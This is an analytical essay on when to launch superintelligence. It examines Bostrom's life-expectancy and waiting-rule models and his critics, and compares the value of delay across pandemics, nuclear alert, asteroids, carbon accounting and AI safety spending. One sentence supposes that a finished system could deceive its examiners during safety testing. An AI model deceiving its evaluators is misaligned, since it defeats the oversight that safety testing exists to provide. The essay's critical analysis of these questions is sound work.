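In the simplest version, the world either launches superintelligence at once or never does. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is around 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, everyone's risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and stays there. At a constant yearly risk, the average remaining life is one divided by the risk, which gives roughly 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

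**(1 − launch risk) × 1,400 > 40**

which is true for any risk below 97%.

The 97% figure depends heavily on how long people would live after launch. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if it also made each year twice as good. The discount rate matters nearly as much. At a 3% discount rate, an expected 1,400 years are worth about 33 years lived now and an expected 40 years are worth about 18, so the limit drops to 44%.

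### The waiting rule

The world can also launch later, after researchers have made the AI safer. Let *m0* be the yearly chance of dying before launch, *m1* the yearly chance after a successful launch, and *p* the risk that the launch kills everyone. The average number of years people can expect, if the launch happens at time *t*, is

**E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) ÷ m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p) ÷ m1**

The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the time they live after it, multiplied by their chance of surviving until then and their chance of surviving the launch itself. A little more waiting raises the total as long as

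**yearly fall in p > m0 × (1 − p) − m1**

With *m0* = 1/40, *m1* = 1/1,400 and *p* = 20%, the right side is 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007 = 0.0193. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the launch risk is falling by more than 1.9 percentage points a year, or 0.16 points a month. This is because 2.5% of people die in a year of waiting, and each misses an 80% chance of a very long life, which is an overall loss of 2 points. The extra year that people live before facing the launch offsets about 0.07 points of that loss.

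This agrees with the formula for the best launch date in Bostrom's appendix. He assumes that safety research removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year, so that *p* = *p0* × e^(−rt), where *p0* is the risk today. The best date is then

**t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) ÷ (m0 − m1)]**

Under this assumption *p* falls by *r* × *p* a year, and the waiting rule gives the same date. If the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, *r* is 0.105 and the risk at first falls by 2.1 percentage points a year. That is only just fast enough to justify waiting, so the best delay is eight months, and the risk at launch is 18.6%.

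| Launch risk today | Fall needed to justify waiting, points per year | Share of the risk that research must remove per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.4 | 91% |
| 5% | 2.3 | 37% |
| 20% | 1.9 | 9% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 2.3% |
| 80% | 0.4 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.06% |

Research would have to be extraordinarily fast to justify any delay when the risk is low. Slow progress is enough when the risk is high, and the best delay can then be long. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years when research removes 10% of the risk a year, but only 1.7 years when it removes 90% a year, because most of the risk is soon gone.

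### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications one after another. The table shows their effect when research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| Version of the model | Fall needed at 20% risk, points per year | Best delay from 20% | Best delay from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 1.9 | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 1.3 | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
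| Also, life after launch is twice as good | 2.9 | None | 6.7 years |
| Also, people are averse to risk | Varies with the delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting favours waiting because it shrinks the value of centuries far in the future but barely changes how bad it is to die next year. If life after launch would be much better, however, discounting favours launching sooner, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. The effect of quality is limited because people must survive the launch to enjoy that life. Even if it were infinitely good, a 20% risk would need to fall by 4.4 percentage points a year to justify waiting.

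To account for risk aversion, Bostrom assumes that the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. Doubling a lifespan then makes it 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would refuse a coin flip between death and twice as many years. The exponent comes from studies of how people value ordinary lengths of life. Applying it to centuries is the same kind of extrapolation as using wage data to price a catastrophe, and someone who cared little about living past 100 would accept far less risk than the model implies.

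### Fast to the capability, then a pause

In the model so far, safety research proceeds at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once the dangerous system existed, because researchers could study it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their work. They would solve the easiest problems first, and progress would then slow down.

In one of his scenarios, the capability is five years away and a launch today would carry a 50% risk. Research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until the system exists. The yearly rate then rises to 70% for about four months, before falling to 25% for the next year and 5% for the five years after that.

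| Stage | Length | Launch risk at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the system exists | 5 years | 39% |
| First months with the system | 0.3 years | 27% |
| The following year | 1 year | 20% |
| Each year after that | 1 year | About 1 point lower |

The risk falls as much in the first months after the system is built as in the five years before. The best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends. If the world could also skip the first five years, the best choice in the model would be to build the system immediately, pause for the same 1.3 years, and launch five years sooner at a risk of 26% instead of 20%. Bostrom summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning fast development followed by a pause before launch.

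The advice follows from assumed rates, and he has no data for them. If research on weaker systems were just as productive, there would be much less reason to save the pause for the end. If the finished system could deceive its examiners, the burst of progress might not happen.

He also models safety tests. A system's initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. The chance that a system fails a test equals its current risk. A single initial test would move the average estimate to about 20% after a pass and 80% after a failure, so the launch date should depend on the results. In the five-year scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years because systems that keep passing can launch early, though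 the risk is slightly higher. Testing doesn't help if a company or government would launch regardless of the results.

Nobody controls the launch date in the way these calculations imply. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early and discredit later ones, push development into secret military projects, or become permanent. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, causing a dangerous jump in AI capabilities when it ends. He is most comfortable with a leading developer using its lead to take precautions, since such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses his model favours.

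### How many people a delay would cost

The model overstates the number of people who would die during a short delay. With a constant 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance of dying each year, about 205 million people in a population of 8.2 billion would die in the first year. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the population. The average person has about 40 years left, but most of today's deaths are among the old, and most people alive now will die decades from now.

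Putting the real death rate into the waiting rule changes the answer a great deal. At a 20% launch risk, the fall needed to justify waiting becomes

**0.0076 × 0.8 − 0.0007 = 0.0054**

or about 0.5 points a year instead of 1.9. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best delay rises from eight months to about 11 years, or somewhat less, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. The correction doesn't favour delays of many decades, when most people now alive would be dying. It also leaves the 97% limit unchanged, because that calculation uses only the average years remaining.

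Age matters even more for individuals. A healthy 20-year-old already has a yearly risk of death of about 0.07%, the same as after a successful launch, and would gain from a year's wait even if the launch became no safer. A patient with a 10% chance of dying this year would gain from waiting only if the launch risk fell by almost 8 percentage points a year. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have the least to lose and the least time to wait. Someone who thinks that about 70 years make a full life would reach the opposite conclusion, since the young would then have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that old age is unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

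### What AI could cure, and how soon

Most people die of ageing and disease, so medicine could in principle prevent most deaths. But no treatment has yet reversed human ageing, and Bostrom calls progress in longevity medicine slow so far. He says he picked the figure of 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily". It describes what would happen if ageing were cured and is not a forecast based on what AI has done in medicine.

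A less ambitious estimate applies the earlier example, a treatment that prevents half of the deaths among the 60% of patients it reaches, to deaths from all causes. A month's delay would then mean about 1.6 million deaths (5.2 million × 50% × 60%) that the treatment would have postponed, or an expected 160,000 if it had a one-in-ten chance of working.

The benefits would also take time to arrive. Häggström reports in *Full speed ahead!* that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, hopes for a century of scientific progress in a decade, so even this optimistic vision spreads the gains over years. Bostrom thinks that AI just short of superintelligence is unlikely to lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need extensive clinical trials and then time to reach people around the world. Yet in his model, a successful launch of superintelligence lowers the death rate on the same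 day. Superintelligence might design better drugs and trials, but researchers would still have to wait to see whether a treatment for ageing kept people alive, unless they found a reliable early sign that it worked.

Slow trials reduce the harm from a delay less than one might expect. If treatments always take ten years after launch to reach patients, delaying the launch by a year still makes them arrive a year later. The table adds such a lag to the waiting rule, and the chance that a safe launch never leads to much longer lives. It keeps Bostrom's death rate and a launch risk of 20%.

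| After a safe launch | Fall needed without discounting, points per year | Fall needed at a 3% discount rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,400-year lives begin at once | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| They begin after ten years | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| There is a 50% chance of them | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| There is a 10% chance of them | 1.4 | None, since a 20% risk isn't worth taking |

The middle column hardly changes because even a tenth of 1,400 years is 140 years, far more than most people have left. Without discounting, a small chance of an enormous lifespan outweighs the rest of the calculation. At a 3% discount rate, the loss from waiting depends strongly on how likely and how distant the treatments are, and there is almost no evidence about either. The last two rows also describe a world in which only half or a tenth of people ever receive the treatments, a concern several of the paper's readers raised.

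Medicine could also advance during a pause, with the help of existing or specialised AI. Bostrom gives the example of a breakthrough that cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years would without it. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it would change his results more than most of the quantities he models in detail. A pause that exempted medical AI would make the breakthrough more likely, and would mean fewer deaths even if it never came.

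### Preferences and consent

Häggström, a mathematician who counts Bostrom among his main influences on AI, finds the paper reckless. He accuses Bostrom of leaving himself the excuse that he was only exploring one moral view, in case anyone objects to a rush towards superintelligence. Policymakers may still take the results as advice.

Bostrom told readers who raised a similar objection that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view a complete ethics. He thinks it may be one part of a sound position, and that examining the parts separately is normal in philosophy. He also writes in the paper that its analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Häggström's worry about how others will use the paper is still reasonable. Bostrom repeats in the conclusions that he leaves impersonal views aside, but the sentence calling surgery the "appropriate analogy" for superintelligence doesn't include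 that qualification and is easy to quote alone.

Häggström also doubts that people want what the model maximises. He guesses, without citing a survey, that the average person would refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. If he is right, the refusal can't be only about lifespan, because a person who refused on those grounds would have to value a life of 1,000 years barely 1% more than one of normal length. More likely, people would distrust the offer or care about what else a catastrophe would destroy.

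Häggström's remedy is to require consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, since he thinks unanimity is too much to ask. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, though he told another critic that a patient needs an analysis of the risks regardless of who makes the final decision. The case for seeking consent is stronger for a launch than for a pause. A pause also affects people who never agreed to it, including patients who might otherwise have lived, but it leaves them with the lives they expected, while a failed launch kills people who had refused the risk.

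### Three per cent at the price of the rest

One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to the 97% limit with a thought experiment. Bostrom writes in a footnote that the launch risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose, then, that a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. The average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than 40, so launching is the better choice under the simple model, even though almost everyone would call it mass murder.

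The reader argues that the original gamble is even worse than the thought experiment. In the thought experiment, 3% of people survive and can rebuild, but the gamble carries a 97% chance that nobody survives. Anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should therefore prefer the thought experiment to the gamble.

Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model only shows when average life expectancy rises, and the later models give lower risk limits. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting a technology proceed. The two cases also differ in fairness, he said, because a lottery leaves some people dead and others with immensely long lives, while everyone meets the same fate if the technology proceeds.

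The reader answered that the same comparison works at the lower risks in the later models. With a starting risk of 50% and research that removes 5% of it a year, the launch in the basic timing model comes when the risk is still 32%. By the same arithmetic, launching then is equivalent to killing about a third of humanity with certainty so that the rest can live for centuries.

The thought experiment is a good argument against using average life expectancy as the only test. It is less relevant to whether people could reasonably agree to a smaller shared risk. A surgeon who kills one patient in 20 to cure the others does wrong, but a patient who accepts a 5% chance of dying in surgery does not, even though the expected number of survivors is the same.

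### Children and the survival of humanity

Bostrom does consider that people care about others. Grandparents may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and grandchildren an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, and he expects these preferences to roughly cancel out. But this covers only people who are already alive. Many people also want to have children, or want humanity to continue after them, and these wishes don't cancel out because no opposing group benefits from extinction.

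Readers disagreed about how strong this wish is. Some pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people who were asked plainly about human extinction didn't find it uniquely bad. Others answered that governments plan for climate change and nuclear waste over many decades, and that any politician would regard the end of humanity as a catastrophe. Bostrom thinks governments act more as if they serve existing citizens than as if they weigh all future people equally. Governments can do this and still regard extinction as a catastrophe, since they can care less about future people but still want there to be some.

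Even a modest concern for future generations has a large effect on the launch date. Another reader reran the basic model assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for those generations. With a starting risk of 20% and research that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the launch moves from eight months to 11 years from now. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch drops from about 19% to 6%. The method is crude because it uses the whole 10% for delay, whether or not the last years of waiting are worth it.

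The waiting rule can include the value people place on humanity's survival. If they valued it as much as all their own possible centuries of life, waiting at a 20% risk would be justified if the risk fell by about 1 percentage point a year, rather than 1.9. If they valued it nine times as much, a fall of 0.2 points a year would be enough.

### The impersonal view

An impersonal view also counts people who may exist in the future, which gives survival far more weight. Bostrom (2003) calculated that if humanity could settle the surrounding cluster of galaxies, each second of delay would lose the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. He still concluded that safety should come before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years uses up only around 1% of a billion-year future. Lowering the risk of losing that future by one percentage point is therefore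 worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By comparison, in the 2026 paper's basic model, a one-point reduction is worth a delay of about six months at a launch risk of 20%.

The two papers are consistent, and their results differ because they count different people. The earlier one already said that someone who counted only existing people should give more weight to speed, and would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first. The 2026 paper quantifies that tradeoff. Häggström is right that the emphasis has changed.

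The 10-million-year figure also has weaknesses. It is based on the assumptions that a life in the distant future counts as much as one today and that failing to create a happy person is a loss comparable to harming an existing one. Many people reject the second assumption. The figure also leaves out the other dangers of delay, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that could destroy civilisation in the meantime.

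Those other dangers set a more practical limit. Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder in which the right time to launch is when safety is improving only as fast as the background risk accumulates. The waiting rule then has almost the same form as before, with the yearly risk of extinction from other causes in place of the yearly chance that a person dies:

**yearly fall in p > background extinction risk × (1 − p)**

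If the launch risk is 20% and the background risk is 0.1% a year, waiting is worthwhile as long as the launch risk falls by more than 0.08 percentage points a year. With a background risk of 1% a year, the launch risk would have to fall by more than 0.8 points a year. That is a larger fall than the 0.5 points a year needed for waiting to benefit existing people when the model uses their real death rate.

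## Whether the costs fit a common scale

A government that wants to slow several dangers needs to know which delay gives the best value. Four scales might allow this comparison: money per unit of time, life-years per unit of time, the cut in risk that would make a delay worth its cost, and the share of income people would give up to avoid the danger. The table applies each scale to all three hazards, using the estimates above and simple arithmetic.

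| Scale | Lockdown | Lower nuclear alert | AI pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money per unit of time | $210bn per month (US) | $0.6m–3.3m a year for each hour of launch delay, monitoring only | $64bn–1.3tn per month (US) |
| Life-years per unit of time | 115,000–230,000 saved by starting a week earlier (England) | No estimate | 1.6 million to 7.3 billion lost per month |
| Break-even cut in risk | 0.007–0.05 percentage points off the average person's chance of dying, per week (UK) | Equal to the attack risk it adds, which is unknown | 0.05–1.9 percentage points off the chance of extinction, per year |
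| Willingness to pay, share of a year's consumption | 28–41%, once | 0.7–24%, every year | 1.8–15.8%, every year for a decade |

### Money and life-years per unit of time

In Brotherhood and his co-authors' model, the best lockdown costs the United States $210 billion in output a month, on top of the losses from people's own caution. That is about $290 million an hour, or 90 to 480 times the cost of an hour of launch delay.

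This doesn't make de-alerting better value, because a country uses each hour of lockdown as it pays for it, while an hour of launch delay is kept on standby. The $600,000 keeps that hour available for a year, but the hour is useful only if a false alarm would otherwise have led to a launch. If such an alarm comes once in 50 years, each useful hour costs $30 million with the cheaper monitoring method and $165 million with the more expensive one. An hour of lockdown then costs only two to ten times as much, and that result depends on a guess about how often such alarms happen.

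The hourly prices also don't scale to longer or shorter delays. The sensors cost $7.2 million a year whether reloading a missile takes 12 hours or a month, but at $600,000 an hour, a month of launch delay would cost about $440 million a year. A single hour of lockdown would cost its full $290 million and have almost no effect on the epidemic. The nuclear price also leaves out the readiness cost, which may be far larger than the cost of monitoring.

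Life-years avoid the problem of comparing money with lives, but the entries in that row still measure different things. The lockdown figure is the number of life-years an earlier start would have saved, based on the 23,000 deaths prevented in the UK Inquiry's model, at 5 to 10 years each. The AI figure is a loss of life-years. Its low end assumes a one-in-ten chance of a treatment that would postpone 1.6 million deaths a month by ten years each. Its high end assumes that all 5.2 million people who die each month would otherwise have lived another 1,400 years. The high end is about 4,500 times the low end, mostly because of different assumptions about medicine after superintelligence.

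If a nuclear attack would kill 100 million people who would otherwise have lived another 40 years, each one-in-a-million increase in the yearly chance of that attack means an expected loss of about 4,000 life-years a year. Nobody knows how much keeping nuclear weapons on lower alert would raise or reduce that chance.

### A field that does price delay

Climate accounting already has a unit for delay, the tonne-year, which is one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air for one year. Two tonnes held for ten years make 20 tonne-years. If a landowner postpones felling a forest, the trees hold their carbon for longer, and some companies want to count that against their own emissions.

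*Unpacking ton-year accounting* (Chay, Badgley and colleagues, 2022) explains how temporary storage is converted into an equivalent amount of emissions. An accountant first chooses a time horizon, after which nothing counts. Over 100 years, an emitted tonne adds up to about 52 tonne-years in the air rather than 100, because oceans and plants gradually absorb part of it. The accountant then calculates the benefit of storage in tonne-years and divides one figure by the other to find how much storage counts as equal to one emitted tonne.

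Two methods give very different values for temporary storage. If a forest stores a tonne for 20 years and then releases it, the Moura Costa method counts 20 tonne-years. The Lashof method counts only the part of the tonne's time in the air that the delay pushes beyond the time horizon, which is 8.4 tonne-years. Offsetting one emitted tonne takes 2.6 tonnes of 20-year storage by the first method and 6.2 by the second. Chay and her co-authors reject the Moura Costa method because it leaves out what happens after the storage ends. It even allows a company that stores one tonne for 100 years to emit 1.91 tonnes.

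The choice of horizon and discount rate matters even more than the choice of method. The table shows how many tonnes someone must store for one year to offset one emitted tonne.

| Method | Horizon | Discount rate | Tonnes needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lashof | 1,000 years | 0% | 1,319 |
| Moura Costa | 1,000 years | 0% | 310 |
| Lashof | 100 years | 0% | 128 |
| Moura Costa | 100 years | 0% | 52 |
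| NCX, a company selling one-year harvest delays, 2021 | 1,000 years | 3.3% | 31 |
| NCX, 2020 | 100 years | 3.3% | 17 |

No measurement can settle the horizon, because it depends on how much one cares about the distant future. Discounting may make sense when comparing economic damage, but as Chay and her co-authors point out, it means that the stored and emitted carbon no longer have the same physical effect.

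A deeper objection is that long-term warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide emitted, and a delayed emission adds to that total like any other. *Methods that equate temporary carbon storage with permanent CO2 emission reductions* (2023) calls such accounting misleading for this reason. If the aim is to stay below a temperature limit by a certain date, storage that ends before then may have little value. *Realizing the social value of impermanent carbon credits* describes this view but doesn't adopt it.

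Tonne-years still measure a real effect, since they are proportional to degree-years of avoided warming, according to *Accounting for the climate benefit of temporary carbon storage in nature*. In slides with the same title, Matthews (2023) recommends reporting them separately and not treating them as equivalent to avoided fossil-fuel emissions.

Temporary storage works better as an offset for a temporary harm. Methane, for example, warms the planet strongly but doesn't last long in the air. *Temporary carbon dioxide removal to offset short-lived climate forcers* (He, Riahi and colleagues, 2026) finds that the amount of temporary removal needed to offset such short-lived gases depends little on the time horizon. *Temporary carbon dioxide removals to offset methane emissions* (2025) estimates that offsetting one tonne of methane requires removing about 87 tonnes of carbon dioxide for 30 years.

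Lockdown studies that stop counting after the first wave treat postponed infections as prevented, which is similar to the mistake in the Moura Costa method. But carbon accountants have an advantage because every tonne of carbon dioxide is alike, whereas an hour of launch delay and a year of AI safety research are not amounts of the same thing.

### Too little warning and more than enough

Equal amounts of time can also have very different values for the same hazard. Asteroids show this clearly, because the response follows simple physics. A spacecraft that hits an asteroid years before a collision changes its speed slightly, so that it reaches the crossing point early or late and misses the Earth. A change in speed also changes how long each orbit takes, which roughly triples the effect:

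**change in speed needed = Earth's radius ÷ (3 × time between impact and collision)**

In September 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across, and changed its speed by about 2.7 millimetres a second. A push of that size takes about 25 years to shift an asteroid by the Earth's radius of 6,400 kilometres. DART took a little over five years from preliminary design to impact. If engineers start work when astronomers find the asteroid, then

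**DART-sized impacts needed = 25 ÷ (years of warning − 5)**

At about $325 million per mission, the cost of the response falls quickly at first and then stops falling.

| Years of warning | Impacts needed | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 or fewer | Too late | – |
| 6 | 25 | $8.1bn |
| 10 | 5 | $1.6bn |
| 30 | 1 | $325m |
| 60 | 1 | $325m |

A defence is possible only with at least six years of warning. Increasing the warning from 6 years to 10 saves $6.5 billion, going from 10 to 30 saves only another $1.3 billion, and going from 30 to 60 saves nothing more. A heavier spacecraft would need less warning and a bigger asteroid would require more, but the pattern would be the same.

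Astronomers can gain this warning without slowing anything. NASA budgeted about $1.2 billion for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will search for asteroids more than 140 metres across. If it found a dangerous one 20 years earlier than other telescopes would have, each year of added warning would cost $60 million. But asteroids of that size hit the Earth only about once in 20,000 years, so the chance of an impact in the next century is roughly 0.5%. Allowing for that, each expected year of warning costs about $12 billion. That is still far less than the $765 billion that a one-year AI pause would cost the United States if the economy caught up within five years. However, a year of asteroid warning is no more like a year of AI pause than an hour of lockdown is like an hour of launch delay.

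The telescope is a useful benchmark because it doesn't reduce output or military readiness. A country that detects an epidemic a week sooner gains as much time to prepare as one that delays it by a week, and it doesn't have to close shops. Before adopting a delay measure, a government should therefore check whether better detection could provide the same time.

Delay beyond a certain threshold also adds little protection against false alarms. In the earlier example from Barrett and his co-authors' model, 0.7% of alarms are still unexplained after 10 minutes and 0.005% after 20. The safety switch in a missile silo adds at least two and a half hours of delay, but nearly all of its value against this kind of alarm comes from the first few minutes.

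### Dividing by the time the response needs

These thresholds suggest a different unit:

**response ratio = added warning ÷ time the response needs**

A ratio of one means the delay alone is long enough for the response. Unlike a number of hours or months, the ratio means the same thing for every hazard.

| Measure | Added warning | Response and time needed | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety switch in missile silos | 2.5 hours | Seeing whether any warheads explode, 20 minutes | 7.5 |
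| Warheads stored apart | 12 hours | The same | 36 |
| Lockdown that delays the peak | 4 weeks | Vaccine as fast as in 2020, 330 days | 0.08 |
| The same lockdown | 4 weeks | Vaccine that meets the 100-day goal | 0.28 |
| AI pause | 1 year | Safety research that takes 1.3 years | 0.8 |
| The same pause | 1 year | Safety research that takes 10 years | 0.1 |
| Asteroid found earlier | 20 years | One DART-sized impact, 30 years | 0.7 |

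The price per hour counts hours beyond those needed, and the ratio corrects for this. Storing warheads apart has a low price per hour partly because it adds so many hours, but a president wouldn't need most of them to recognise a false alarm. The ratio also shows that a faster response can be worth as much as a longer delay. For example, meeting the 100-day vaccine goal would more than triple the ratio for the same four-week lockdown.

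Dividing the time a measure buys by the time the response needs has two serious faults. The first is that the ratio ignores the warning people already have. Two added years give a ratio of 0.07 for any asteroid that needs 30 years, but they make a defence possible if astronomers already have four years of warning and are useless if they have one. The second is that the time needed may be unknown or may not be a single figure. Nobody knows it for AI, and the 1.3 years comes from one of Bostrom's scenarios and rests on assumed rates of research. A lockdown buys time for several responses with different lead times, so four weeks may be plenty for freeing hospital beds and far too short for a vaccine.

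A better question is how much a delay raises the chance that the response is ready in time. Suppose that making AI safe will take between zero and ten years, with every length equally likely, and the world has three years. A fourth year raises the chance of finishing from 30% to 40%. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% when the work is unfinished and zero when it is finished, the extra year lowers the overall risk by two percentage points. If the work is instead certain to take at least eight years, a fourth year doesn't lower the risk.

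### Break-even risk reduction

This way of counting gives the third row of the first table, the smallest cut in risk that would justify the delay. It is the best of the four scales because it doesn't assume that every hour or month is equally useful. A delay too short to help removes no risk, so it doesn't reach that minimum.

At £9.7 billion a week, the British lockdown would need to save about 4,900 lives a week to break even if each life is valued at £2 million, or 32,000 if each is valued at £300,000. In a population of 67 million, that means cutting the average person's chance of dying by 0.007 to 0.05 percentage points for each week of lockdown, or by 0.4 to 2.5 points over a year. A one-year AI pause would need to cut the risk of extinction by 0.05 points if the economy catches up, by one point if the lost output is permanent, and by 1.9 points under Bostrom's basic waiting rule.

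So for people alive today, the two measures have break-evens of roughly the same size, but the units are not quite the same. A typical Covid-19 victim lost perhaps 5 to 10 years of healthy life, while the average person would lose about 40 in a catastrophe that killed everyone. One point of extinction risk therefore puts at least four times as many years at stake, even before counting people not yet born.

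For nuclear weapons, the financial cost of delay measures hardly matters. Putting sensors on every American silo missile would be worth the money if it allowed the yearly chance of a war that killed 100 million people to fall by one in 50 million. The added risk of attack from keeping missiles on lower alert may matter far more than the money.

A break-even figure is the least a delay must achieve to be worthwhile, and none of these figures shows that a delay would achieve that much. The evidence about what a delay achieves is reasonably good for lockdowns, poor for nuclear alert and almost non-existent for an AI pause.

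The scale also depends on whose lives are counted. In Bostrom's 2026 model, which counts only existing people, reducing AI risk by one percentage point is worth about half a year of delay. In *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003), which also counts everyone who might live in the future, the same reduction is worth over 10 million years. The table shows intermediate values, assuming a launch risk of 20%.

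| Whose lives count | Yearly fall in risk needed to justify waiting | Delay worth accepting for one point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing people, basic model | 1.9 points | 6 months |
| Existing people, actual death rate | 0.5 points | Nearly 2 years |
| Everyone, with a 3% discount rate | 2.4 points | 5 months |
| Everyone, with a 0.1% discount rate | 0.08 points | 12.5 years |
| Everyone for a billion years, with no discounting | 0.00000008 points | 12.5 million years |

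The last three rows ignore the value of life before the launch and the danger of other catastrophes in the meantime. They show that counting future people isn't enough to justify a delay of millions of years. With an ordinary 3% discount rate, someone who counts everyone would accept about as short a delay as someone who counts only the living. Bostrom's 2003 argument still holds with some discounting, but not at the rates governments use for public projects.

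Bostrom also noted in 2003 that if nobody now alive will survive to enjoy the distant future, existing people would lose about 40 years each to extinction. He put that loss in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease. On that view, a delay that lowers the risk is still valuable but competes with other good causes. He has advised readers of the later paper not to fixate on its exact numbers, and the spread in this table supports that advice.

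### What people would give up

Willingness to pay puts every danger on the scale of ordinary income. Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, asked how much of one year's consumption Americans would give up to avoid the deaths from an uncontrolled epidemic. Their formula is

**share of a year's consumption ≈ added risk of death × years lost per death × value of a year of life**

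They valued a year of life at six times what a person consumes in a year, and estimated that each victim would lose 14.5 years. At a death rate of 0.81%, the lost years are worth 0.0081 × 14.5 × 6 = 70% of a year's consumption, and at a rate of 0.44% they are worth 38%.

These shares are too high, because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. Hall and his co-authors correct for this by dividing each share by one plus the share, so 70% becomes 41% (0.70 ÷ 1.70) and 38% becomes 28%. The figures leave out illness among survivors, lost schooling and the unequal effect on poor households.

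Other economists put very different prices on the same epidemic. The 41% from Hall and his co-authors comes to $6.1 trillion, which they compare with $7.9 trillion from Greenstone and Nigam, $12.4 trillion from Thunström and colleagues, and $65 trillion from Zingales, who assumed 7.2 million deaths and 50 years of life lost per death. Willingness to pay is a common scale only if everyone uses the same assumptions about deaths and the value of life.

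The nuclear entry in the first table applies their formula to a mistaken launch, assumed to kill 100 million of 340 million Americans, each losing 40 years. Halving a yearly risk of 0.9%, the median in Barrett and his co-authors' model, would be worth 24% of consumption every year, while halving a risk of 0.02%, the low end of their range, would be worth 0.7%. The scale works, but its results can't be more certain than the risk estimates used.

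### From Covid-19 to AI

Jones uses the pandemic as a benchmark for AI. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP while facing a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. If advanced AI is at least as dangerous, he argues, spending a similar share on making it safer could be worthwhile. He also quotes the 28% as a share of GDP, but the original figure is a share of consumption. Based on his figures of $56,000 of consumption and $85,000 of GDP per person, that is about 18% of GDP.

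Much of the 4% came from voluntary distancing and disrupted trade, so it isn't really an amount the country chose to give up. The 1.3 million American deaths happened despite all this caution, so they don't measure how much risk the 4% removed. Fernández-Villaverde and Jones (2020) found places with every combination of high or low deaths and large or small losses of GDP. New York City and the United Kingdom did badly on both, while Germany and South Korea did well on both. Jones accepts that the analogy has many limits. He notes that the pandemic was fairly short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

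His argument for AI doesn't depend on the analogy alone. Society should raise safety spending until a little more costs as much as the lives it can be expected to save. Let *s* be the share of income spent on safety. Raising that spending by 1% costs 0.01 × *s* of income. Jones assumes that this would lower the risk of extinction by at least 0.01% of its current level, that the risk is 1%, and that an average American's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption ($10 million ÷ $56,000). The benefit is then 0.0001 × 0.01 × 180 of current consumption, which is what remains after safety spending, or 1 − *s*. Setting the cost equal to the benefit gives

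**s ÷ (1 − s) = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%**

Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure, since the effect of extra spending changes as spending grows. The 0.01 is a value he finds plausible rather than one he measured. In his full model, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. It is zero if the risk is 0.1%, so 1.8% is a lower bound only if one accepts his inputs.

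The arithmetic also has a problem, because the model seems to include ten years of spending in the gain in safety but only one year in the cost. Spending 15.8% of $56,000 every year for ten years costs about $88,000 per person. In the model this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which at $10 million per life is worth only $33,000. If both the gain and the cost cover the whole decade, the 1.8% becomes 0.18% a year, and the best spending in the main case is zero.

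His case for large spending can still hold after this correction if the risk is higher. With a risk of 10%, the corrected model gives 15.8% a year again, and with 5% it gives 8.3%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. So large safety budgets make sense for someone who accepts those estimates, but not for someone who thinks the risk is 1%.

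None of this shows how much money a given delay is worth. Jones considers spending to make AI safer while development continues, and a pause would be worth a similar sacrifice only if it reduced the risk as much. His estimates of the best level of spending also depend much less on ethical assumptions than estimates of acceptable delay do. In the original model, counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Spending can never exceed all of GDP, whereas the acceptable delay can grow from months to millions of years.

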